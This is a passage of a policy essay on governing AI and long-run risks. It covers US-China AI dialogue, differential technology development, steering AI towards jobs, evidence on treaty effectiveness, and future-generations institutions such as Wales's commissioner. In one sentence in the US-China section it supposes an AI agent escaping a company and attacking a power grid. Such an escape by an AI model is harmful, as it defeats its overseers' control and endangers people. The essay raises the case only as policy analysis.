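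Even a company with good intentions lacks the authority to decide how fast the world should adopt AI. Its managers answer to investors, and they can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. Competing companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. Amodei accepts much of this objection. He writes that society must have a say, and he wants government to make the limits binding. But governments depend on the companies for much of what they know about the models, so evaluators need enough independence and expertise to disagree with the companies.

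### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States saw them more as a matter of national security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

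Trump and Xi revived the talks in May 2026. The table shows what their governments have announced since then.

| Meeting in 2026 | Agreed | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the two governments on AI | Agenda and participants |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
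| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions count, and how to check |

Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls. Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House that week. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

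*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and China's State Council said "in November". The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries' armed forces are to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

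If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning through a channel between the two governments could prevent this dangerous misunderstanding. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify a warning. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

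The company responsible would also have to tell its own government promptly, and the government would have to admit a failure to its main rival. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that neither side has promised to slow AI down.

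Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an attack. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved but has little control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

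Inspectors would struggle to check whether a country was keeping even a precise promise, because it could change a weapon's software after they left. The pledge may still be useful if it leads officers to write similar rules for their own forces. CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries agree on specific red lines instead.

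Modest talks may be the most that either government will accept for now. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical advice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and keeping export controls off the agenda. Tsinghua CISS would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, which threatens both countries. Such cooperation also serves short-term national interests. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. But technical advice does little to change the incentives to race, and each side has the most to offer the other on chips.

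Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Countries outside the two powers

Like the bystanders in the ten-state example, most countries could suffer from an AI disaster without having any influence over the companies that caused it. They might also lose access to the technology. Foreign customers had no say in the decision when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its models in June.

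Rivalry brings these countries some benefits, at least for now. Chinese companies give away capable models that anyone can download and adapt, partly to win users from American rivals. Governments in the Gulf have attracted data centres by offering cheap energy and capital. Data centres in Southeast Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies, but could lose that business under the American restrictions of November.

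A few countries have more influence because they control part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory the chips need. American export controls would be far weaker without these countries' help. They could ask for a say in safety rules in return, but all three depend on American military protection and would find it hard to refuse American requests.

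Other governments can bring the rivals together. Britain persuaded both to sign a declaration on AI risks in 2023, and Switzerland hosted their 2024 talks. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for safety research. A neutral country could also pass on warnings when the two governments are not speaking, or host a laboratory where experts from both sides develop tests.

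However, hosting talks does not make the participants compromise. At the 2025 Paris summit, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, points to China's 2025 proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. Many developing countries may welcome its offer of shared technology. But if the United States stays out, an organisation led by China could become another part of the contest.

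## Choosing which AI technologies come first

Amodei's proposals would slow the development of all the most capable AI models. Governments could also try to change the order in which AI technologies arrive, for example by paying for software that repairs security flaws before attackers can use AI to find them.

Differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. In a 2014 passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, he argued that even if a technology is sure to arrive, it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context".

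### How one technology can make another safer

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take low-emission energy as their model because it reduces the harm from fossil fuels without requiring people to give up electricity. They describe three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology, a defensive technology protects people without changing it, and a substitute offers similar benefits with less risk. The table gives examples of each.

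| Kind | Climate | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Carbon capture at a power station | Weakened germs for laboratory work | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Defensive | Sea walls | Vaccines | Software that finds and repairs security flaws |
| Substitute | Solar panels | Harmless imitation viruses for research | A model that only designs proteins, instead of a general-purpose agent |

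Protecting one group can endanger another. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the paper, gives the examples of large cars, which shift the danger of a crash onto people in smaller cars, and flood barriers that increase erosion on neighbouring land.

Dafoe, one of the paper's co-authors, has argued that competition pushes states to adopt powerful technologies. That argument is compatible with the paper's approach, since a state rarely falls behind its rivals by building defences. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread, as solar power did after fossil fuels were already in wide use.

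Sandbrink et al. first presented the idea as a principle for innovation policy. In a revised version they call it one lens among several, and in the published article (Sandbrink et al., 2024, in *Risk-sensitive innovation*) they replace Bostrom's term. The approach is useful only if governments can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, which they think is sometimes possible.

### Whether order matters more than speed

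Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that the order of discoveries matters much more for the distant future than the overall speed of progress. He agrees that faster progress would greatly improve life over the next century. But physical limits must eventually slow growth almost to nothing, and people who live after that will be about equally well off whether their ancestors got there early or late. If the world of 1800 had suddenly gained the technology of 1900, people in the 19th century would have lived better, but later history would have happened a hundred years sooner.

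Christiano also doubts that speeding up progress in general makes humanity much more likely to survive. Most dangers that could permanently damage civilisation come from human technology, so faster progress brings both the dangers and the defences forward.

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If both technologies arrive a year sooner, the risk is the same. If only the defence arrives five years sooner, the risk falls to 4.9%.

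Natural disasters are an exception, because asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions happen regardless of how fast technology advances. Christiano put this risk below 0.01% a year, so gaining a year of progress would help very little. A more serious objection is that people know fairly well how to speed up research in general, but not how to redirect it reliably or how to tell whether the new direction is better.

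Speeding up all progress can also shorten the dangerous period. If progress became 10% faster, the two technologies in the example would arrive after 18.2 and 27.3 years, and the risk would fall to 8.7%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this argument formally and adds that richer societies give up more for safety. In its model, faster growth may increase the danger in the short run but usually reduces the total risk, except when policy is very bad or speed itself creates danger. Speed may create danger in AI, because racing leaves less time to test each model. Even without that problem, speeding everything up by 10% reduces the risk in the example far less than bringing the defence forward by five years.

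### What a year of science is worth

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimated whether faster science is still worth having if it also brings catastrophic risks sooner. Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. He considered only biological risk and made these main assumptions:

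- A year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25% for good, and accounts for about 56% of a normal year's gain in life expectancy.
- The benefits take 74 years to reach the average person. Turning research into technology takes 20 years, and spreading it around the world takes another 54.
- From about 2038, small groups can design deadly viruses, which adds an amount d to everyone's annual risk of death. Stopping science for a year delays this by a year.
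- Each year there is a 2% chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of a policy. Distant effects therefore count for less.

Clancy illustrates the calculation with a parent who cares equally about a child and a future grandchild. An extra year of danger threatens both lives, so the total expected loss is 2d. A year of science comes too late for the child but improves the grandchild's life by about 0.13% through higher income and 0.26% through better health, or 0.39% in total. The parent breaks even when d is half of that, about 0.2%. In Clancy's full models, the break-even value is 0.13% to 0.15%. Even the lower figure would mean about 10 million extra deaths a year, roughly as many as COVID-19 caused in 2021.

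To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a forecasting tournament in which biosecurity experts debated with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The table gives his results from the version that treats health more realistically.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added annual risk of death (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Annual risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
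| Benefit of $1 spent on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years | About 95 years |

The benefit is a multiple of the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The last row gives the value of the future in years of the world's present welfare.

If extinction is left out, both groups' forecasts are far below the break-even level and science is an excellent investment. Including extinction changes the result because a year of science is worth only 2% to 3% of one year of the world's present welfare, and even a tiny chance of losing a long future can outweigh that.

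Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right, partly because the few available track records favour them. He also allows that scientists may have already made the dangerous discoveries, and that faster science may shorten the period of danger. Altogether he sees about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He does not multiply this chance by the value of the future, because he distrusts models that extend so far beyond experience. But on his figures, a 6% chance would outweigh the benefits if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, not counting the cases in which faster science makes people safer.

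The estimate is for average science, so a government can't use it to decide which projects to fund. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals with separate policies, which is compatible with Christiano's approach.

### Defensive acceleration and public projects

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. Bostrom had suggested in 2019 that widely available weapons of mass destruction might require constant surveillance of everyone or a single world power, and Buterin wanted to avoid both. He favours defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, such as air filters, vaccines and encryption. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, his approach relies more on speeding up defence than on slowing down dangerous technologies. The startup investor Entrepreneur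 First has run a programme for founders who want to build such defences.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a longer list of projects for governments. In *Preparing for Launch*, the introduction to the institute's 2025 collection of proposals, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that the order in which AI gains abilities is unusually easy to change. AI improves fastest where data is plentiful and people can quickly check its answers and put them to use. A government can therefore bring a useful application forward by releasing scientific data that now sits on hard drives in agencies and universities.

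Companies have little reason to develop some of the most useful applications, such as medicines that nobody can patent or AI that repeats published studies to check them. The collection proposes that public money pay for projects like these:

- rewriting widely used open-source code automatically, to remove a common kind of security flaw;
- reading the genetic material in samples to detect new disease outbreaks early;
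- building a database of a million peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins), which could train AI to find new antibiotics.

Fist and colleagues think software and biology need different strategies. A software company can use the same AI that attackers use and send a fix to millions of computers within days. But a biological virus could spread much faster than anyone could install germ-killing lamps or produce a vaccine. In biology, they would therefore also restrict some dangerous tools and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders and customers.

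They also warned against paying for defences too early. Proving mathematically that all critical software was secure would have been extremely expensive in 2025, so they recommended preparing to do it once better AI made it affordable. AI models have since become much better at programming and formal proof, so that time may be close.

Software defence has produced the clearest results so far. Fist and colleagues report that Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, so Google could have it repaired before they used it. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a contest in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 software flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws.

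Public programmes for AI in science have grown too. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to build a platform for training AI on its scientific data. The next month the National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme for independent research teams that resembles one of the Institute for Progress's proposals.

Spending on protection has been small by comparison. Fist and colleagues estimate that technical research on AI misuse and loss of control receives roughly $100 million a year, less than 1% of what Operation Warp Speed committed in 2020. The US government has also cancelled mRNA projects, although adaptable vaccines are among the defences Fist and colleagues want to speed up.

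### Steering AI towards better jobs

Governments may also want to steer AI for economic reasons. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which innovations would raise demand for labour and create better-paid jobs. In their model, an innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful instead of replacing it, and if it concerns goods that take a lot of labour to produce. It also does more good if the workers who gain have low incomes.

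*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek, 2020), a set of slides on an earlier version, gives the examples of digital assistants (such as Google Maps), augmented-reality devices that help people do more skilled work, and platforms that connect workers with unmet demand. These technologies can still hurt some workers. For example, navigation software let newcomers compete with taxi drivers who had spent years memorising a city's streets.

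A government can subsidise innovations of this kind or tax those that replace workers, such as robots. In Korinek's version, the right tax depends on how much a technology benefits workers and owners of capital, and on how much an extra dollar is worth to each group.

Suppose one AI product would raise owners' income by 14 and cut wages by 4, while another would raise owners' income by 1 and wages by 5. Owners prefer the first. The government could steer them to the second, or allow the first and tax owners to give workers 9, which also leaves workers 5 better off. If 80% of the tax money reaches workers, owners pay 11.25 and keep 2.75, which is more than the 1 they would gain under steering, so redistribution is better. If only half reaches workers, owners pay 18, which is more than the 14 they gain, so steering is better. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more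 when the welfare system is less efficient.

They expect steering to become more valuable as AI reduces the value of labour, then less valuable past a certain point. If a person costs $20 an hour and AI can do the same work for $18, keeping the person in the job costs an extra $2 an hour. If AI's price falls to $1, keeping them in it costs an extra $19, and the government would do better to let AI do the work and give the person most of the savings. Steering should then aim more directly at human well-being than at making labour productive.

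This argument assumes that governments will redistribute the money. In *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek instead assumes that people need jobs, either for meaning or because paying them without work is politically too difficult. If that remains true, governments may have reason to keep steering long after it has become expensive.

The model also doesn't show that officials can recognise labour-friendly technology in advance. The evidence from car patents suggests that prices can redirect research, but engineers can tell an electric motor from a petrol engine more easily than they can tell AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. An AI model that helps a lawyer this year may do the whole job next year. National policy may also overlook workers abroad. For example, an American company's AI could replace call-centre workers in the Philippines,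 who have no vote in the United States.

### Whether governments can choose well

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, supports the goal but doubts that most technologies divide neatly into protective and dangerous ones. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country with one might strike first and rely on it to stop a weakened retaliation. Even vaccines could protect an army that planned to release a disease.

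In software, defensive and offensive tools overlap almost completely, because the same program finds flaws for both defenders and attackers. Defenders still have an advantage if they can examine their code before releasing it. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and many hospitals and small companies install security updates late. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could design technologies that work only for defence. Some technologies already come close. An air filter, for example, is of little use for spreading a virus.

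Poor forecasting is a harder problem. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help protect people from tiny self-replicating machines. Many researchers now consider superintelligence the greater danger. John von Neumann's 1955 predictions about automation and climate change were remarkably good, but he also expected cheap nuclear energy and widespread geoengineering. One of Nielsen's examples of a clearly protective technology is fire-resistant building material, but asbestos was once used for this purpose and turned out to be harmful.

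Fist and colleagues would rely less on long-range forecasts and more on tests of the newest models. If a company finds a dangerous ability in its model before others can match it, governments can prepare in the meantime. This could work well for protective masks or software repairs, which take weeks or months. It is much less useful for defences that take years to build, so governments still have to pay for some of those before they know whether the threat is real.

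Another option is to let companies choose their own research and make them pay for any harm. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that such liability usually works better than restrictions imposed in advance, though this depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst disasters, such as a pandemic.

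Rivals may also copy a dangerous technology that one country has delayed. Bostrom warned that a single violation of a ban could be fatal if the technology can replicate itself. Nielsen replies that a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. His argument is convincing for DNA screening, which makes an attack harder even if some companies abroad don't screen, but less so for AI software, because anyone can copy a published model. Speeding up defences is safer in this respect, since they often remain useful even if rivals refuse to cooperate.

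A government can also describe its own military aims as defensive. Fist and colleagues want the United States to use its lead in AI, and the time it gains from chip export controls, to build protective technologies first. Other countries have no assurance that it would use the lead this way. One test of whether a technology is protective is whether a government would object to its rival having it. The United States would lose nothing if every Chinese hospital had better air filters, but it would worry about a Chinese missile shield. Governments are unlikely to apply this test to their own weapons, so people outside the armed forces need to review decisions about what counts as protective. Nielsen recommends independent assessments from several sources and regular reassessment.

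### When national advantage also helps the world

Software security is one of the best candidates for national funding. Companies and governments in rival countries use many of the same open-source programs, so a country that pays to repair one protects itself and everyone else who uses it. Unlike a missile shield, the repair doesn't give other countries a reason to build more weapons.

Intelligence agencies have a competing interest, because they use unrepaired flaws to spy on other countries. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool, and within weeks other attackers used it to spread malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. If AI finds many more flaws, governments will have to decide more often whether to report them or keep them secret.

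Early detection of disease also serves both interests, since a country that discovers an outbreak quickly can protect its own people and warn others. But the country that gives the warning may suffer for it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Such restrictions give countries a reason not to report outbreaks, and funding detection equipment doesn't remove that reason.

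National advantage gives states much less reason to support technologies that mainly help people in poor countries. Fist and colleagues cite global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Trefethen expected that most would not be available within five years because the science is difficult and commercial incentives are weak.

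## Treaties and institutions meant to bind governments to long-run interests

The Montreal Protocol largely ended the use of CFCs, while the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons from the start. Researchers have to compare many treaties to learn which outcome is more typical.

### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University, and his colleagues published a review of research on treaties in the journal *PNAS*. According to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects with statistics. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

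The studies measured different things, such as trade, child labour and pollution, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A 10% fall in pollution with a standard error of 4 points has a Z-statistic of 2.5, which chance would rarely produce. A 2% fall with a standard error of 0.5 points has a Z-statistic of 4, although the effect is much smaller. The review can therefore show how clearly an effect can be distinguished from chance, but not how large it is.

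Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour, but nearly every country joined it within a few years, so researchers had few non-members to compare with its members. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face little penalty for violations.

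The review also compared four ways of holding states to a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was linked to better results. Enforcement includes penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Treaties negotiated by a small number of countries also tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators at large meetings weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

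The Montreal Protocol, with its trade restrictions, fits the finding on enforcement. But negotiators don't include penalties at random, and states that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept them. The title of the summary also overstates the evidence. There are more than 250,000 treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied some too little to detect a benefit. The review gives good reason to doubt a new treaty without penalties, but it doesn't prove that most treaties fail.

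### Why members differ from non-members

Suppose emissions are already falling by 3% a year in five countries and are steady in five others. The first five sign a treaty to cut emissions by 10% in five years. Their emissions fall by 14% over that period, while the other countries' emissions stay the same. The treaty appears to have worked, but its members were already on course to exceed the target without it. Researchers call this selection bias, because the countries that chose to join were already different from those that didn't.

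*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares such treaties to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. It argues that researchers should look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Deeper treaties are harder to keep. In one model, two countries that tax each other's goods agree to lower their tariffs, and each threatens to raise them again if the other cheats. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but the deepest reduction that can last, about 37%, requires a threat of permanent retaliation. If governments cannot punish cheating, they will tend to sign shallow treaties and then comply with them. An agreement to give up a technology with a large military advantage would be very deep, so good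 compliance with easier treaties is little evidence that it would hold.

Selection bias can also hide a treaty's effect if researchers correct for it badly. Several studies found that the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required European countries and Canada to cut sulphur emissions, had no effect. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, tested it and two later protocols with a different method. For each member, Isaksen built a "synthetic" country, a weighted mixture of non-members whose combined emissions had followed almost the same path as the member's before the treaty. The estimated effect is the gap between the member's emissions and the synthetic country's after the treaty.

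| Protocol | Pollutant | Starting year | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Sulphur dioxide | 1980 | −23% | −22% |
| Sofia, 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | 1987 | −11% | −18% |
| Geneva, 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | 1990 | −15% | −20% |

Isaksen thinks earlier studies missed the Helsinki Protocol's effect mainly because they gave each country its own time trend, which absorbed most of it. But her result depends heavily on the starting year. The whole gap in sulphur emissions opened between 1980 and 1985, before most governments could have been carrying out a protocol they signed in July 1985. If she uses 1987 as the starting year, when the protocol took legal force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant.

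Governments may have acted early, because they had signed a general convention on air pollution in 1979 and the protocol counted cuts from 1980. Or the countries that joined may have been the ones already cutting sulphur, as Isaksen concedes. The evidence is better for nitrogen oxides, where most of the gap opened after the protocol.

In a review of research on compliance, the political scientist Beth Simmons warned that the methods for correcting selection bias are very imperfect. She and Daniel Hopkins also argued, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them. A government that signs willingly may be followed by one that would rather not comply, and the treaty can then constrain the new government.

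### The Welsh Act and its commissioner

Treaties are meant to bind governments from outside. Some countries have instead created domestic institutions to make their governments consider people who cannot yet vote.

The Well-being of Future Generations Act, which the Welsh parliament passed in 2015, is the best-known attempt to bind a government to long-run interests. It requires public bodies to pursue sustainable development and to work towards seven goals, including a healthier and a more prosperous Wales. These bodies must also consider the long term, try to prevent problems, and involve the people affected.

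Wales's Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies on their duties under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body, which must respond to the resulting recommendations but need not follow them. Commissioners have used this power only twice, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's review of the Act's first ten years. The office costs about £1.6 million a year, or £1 for roughly every £19,000 of Welsh public sector spending. Ministers set its budget, although they are among those it is supposed to criticise.

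Nobody has yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision in court. The committee found good practice in some places but no change across the whole system, and recommended that commissioners be able to start legal challenges. The previous government had said it saw no need for more enforcement, because the Act was meant to encourage better decisions.

### How much the Act explains about the M4

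Traffic often queues on the M4 motorway where it narrows at a pair of tunnels in Newport, in south-east Wales. The Welsh Government planned a new 23 km section south of the city, across a protected wetland called the Gwent Levels. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it at a public inquiry in 2017 and 2018. In her *Proof of evidence*, she argued that a new road was not in the best interests of future generations. The government, which was bound by the same Act, argued for the road, and the inspector recommended building it.

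In June 2019 First Minister Mark Drakeford refused to approve the road. His decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (2019), gives two reasons and treats each as sufficient. The cabinet had decided in April not to pay for the road, given its other plans. Drakeford also gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage to the wetland's wildlife and historic landscape.

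Drakeford names the Act in one short paragraph of the letter, where he concludes only that refusing the road would not breach it. He also lists the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires, among the many things he considered.

The Act had been in force since 2016, and the government had promoted the road for most of that time, until the money available and the person in charge changed. BBC News (2019) attributed the reversal to the change of leader, since Drakeford had always been less enthusiastic about the project than his predecessor, Carwyn Jones. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reports that even after winning the argument, Howe arranged a meeting with officials because she and they interpreted the Act in fundamentally different ways.

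The Act probably helped the road's opponents by giving them an official ally and a legal argument. It may also have made it easier for Drakeford to put the wetland first. A decision letter is a poor record of that kind of influence, because it is written mainly to survive a challenge in court. Still, money and a new leader seem enough to explain why the road was refused.

In October 2026 a new Plaid Cymru government reopened the question by announcing an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). According to *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026), the government has ruled out the route that Drakeford refused, but the study could still lead to a new motorway. An earlier review left out tolls because ministers were not pursuing them, which *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026) calls circular.

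Howe's successor, Derek Walker, had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price (2026), *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Labour cancelled the road when it was in government, but on 21 October it tabled a motion calling for an M4 relief road (Groves (2026), *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). Governments under the same Act have promoted the road, cancelled it and started looking at alternatives that may include another motorway.

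### Finland, Hungary and the United Nations

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also studies the effects of new technology, but it rarely handles bills and cannot block one. In 2018 it published a survey of 100 technologies that could transform society over the next 20 years, but no ministry had to act on it. It is hard to name a law that the committee changed. Yet it has survived for more than 30 years, and parliaments in Chile, Lithuania and Uruguay have set up similar committees.

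Hungary went much further. In 2008 its parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints, comment on bills and intervene in court cases. He opposed a NATO radar station on a protected hill near Pécs, and in 2010 the Supreme Court cancelled its permit. Local campaigners had fought the radar for years, so the cancellation was only partly his doing.

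A new government with a two-thirds majority then rewrote the constitution. In 2012 it replaced the separate office with a deputy under a general ombudsman. The deputy can still investigate and advise but is much less independent. Academics told the Senedd committee that Israel had a commissioner who could delay legislation, but abolished the post after a single term.

These cases suggest that a guardian strong enough to obstruct a government may not last long. But there are only two cases, and Hungary merged other specialised ombudsmen at the same time, so Fülöp's powers may not be why his office was merged.

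The UN's Declaration on Future Generations has no powers and creates no court or penalty. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the declaration, governments promise to take account of future people in their decisions and plan to review progress at a high-level meeting in the session that begins in 2028. It gave nobody a way to object when the United States and Russia let the last treaty limits on their nuclear arsenals expire in February 2026.

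### The German climate ruling

Courts can compel a government in ways that a commissioner cannot, if the constitution contains a duty they can enforce. Since 1994, Germany's constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, in view of its responsibility towards future generations.

A 2019 law committed Germany to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but postponed most decisions about later cuts. Young people challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court used an estimate by the government's environmental advisers that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward and still do its share to hold warming to 1.75°C. The emissions the law allowed up to 2030 would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of that total, enough for about two years at the rate planned for 2030.

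In March 2021 the court ruled that the law was partly unconstitutional. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so the small emissions budget left after 2030 could force very severe restrictions on the complainants' freedom. The judges told parliament to set out the emissions cuts for the years after 2030 by the end of 2022.

This reasoning relied on the rights of people already alive. The court said that unborn people do not yet have enforceable individual rights, although the state has a general duty to protect the environment for them. It also rejected the claims of complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal. The ruling therefore did more to address the conflict between generations of Germans than the conflict between countries.

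Parliament acted within three months and went further than the court had required. It raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the net-zero emissions date from 2050 to 2045. The ruling clearly affected the timing, but an election was also due in September, the Greens were polling well, and the European Union had just raised its own target. In 2024 a different coalition weakened the law by ending the requirement that a ministry produce an emergency plan when its sector missed its yearly limit. The coalition kept the targets but made ministers less directly answerable for missing them.

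### Guardians, rivals and cheap promises

Critics object that nobody elected these guardians and that the people they claim to represent cannot correct them. Howe, for example, opposed the M4 road on behalf of future generations, but a future resident of Newport might prefer a quicker journey to an intact wetland. The government's assessment found that the road would moderately benefit single parents and deprived communities.

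Defenders can reply that some interests are easy to predict. Future people will almost certainly want clean water and a stable climate, whatever they think of motorways. The Welsh commissioner also only advises elected ministers, who make the decisions. This second defence would be weaker if commissioners could take ministers to court, though judges would then make the final decision. Guardians have the best claim to speak when a decision is hard to reverse, because a later generation can build a road but cannot bring back an extinct species.

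Domestic institutions also do not remove the pressure from rival states. In the ten-state example, a guardian who persuaded one state to give up the technology would help the world but leave that state worse off, so its next government would have good reason to ignore the guardian or abolish the post.

The German judges answered a version of this objection by holding that Germany could not excuse its own emissions by pointing to other countries', and that its constitution also required it to seek international agreement. A country that has bound itself by law may be easier to trust in negotiations. But the incentive to defect remains, and a rival has to believe that the law will survive the next election. Domestic guardians are likely to achieve more on matters such as roads, pensions and nuclear waste, where a government loses little to other states by being careful.

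A government can sign a declaration and change nothing. Supporters of declarations can take some encouragement from Hoffman's review, in which studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than those that started at ratification, and studies that started when the treaty took legal force found none. Poirier told Nautilus that the negotiations, and the public attention they attract, may matter more than enforcing the law years later. But the studies would show the same pattern if governments signed when they were already changing course, as they may have done with sulphur. Even if Poirier is right, the benefit comes from negotiating over specific commitments, and the UN declaration contains few.

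### The missing comparisons

No one has measured what Wales would have done without its Act. Audit Wales told the Senedd committee that even judging the Act's value for money would be difficult or impossible. A research fellow planned an evaluation for the previous Welsh Government, which left its successor to decide whether to carry it out.

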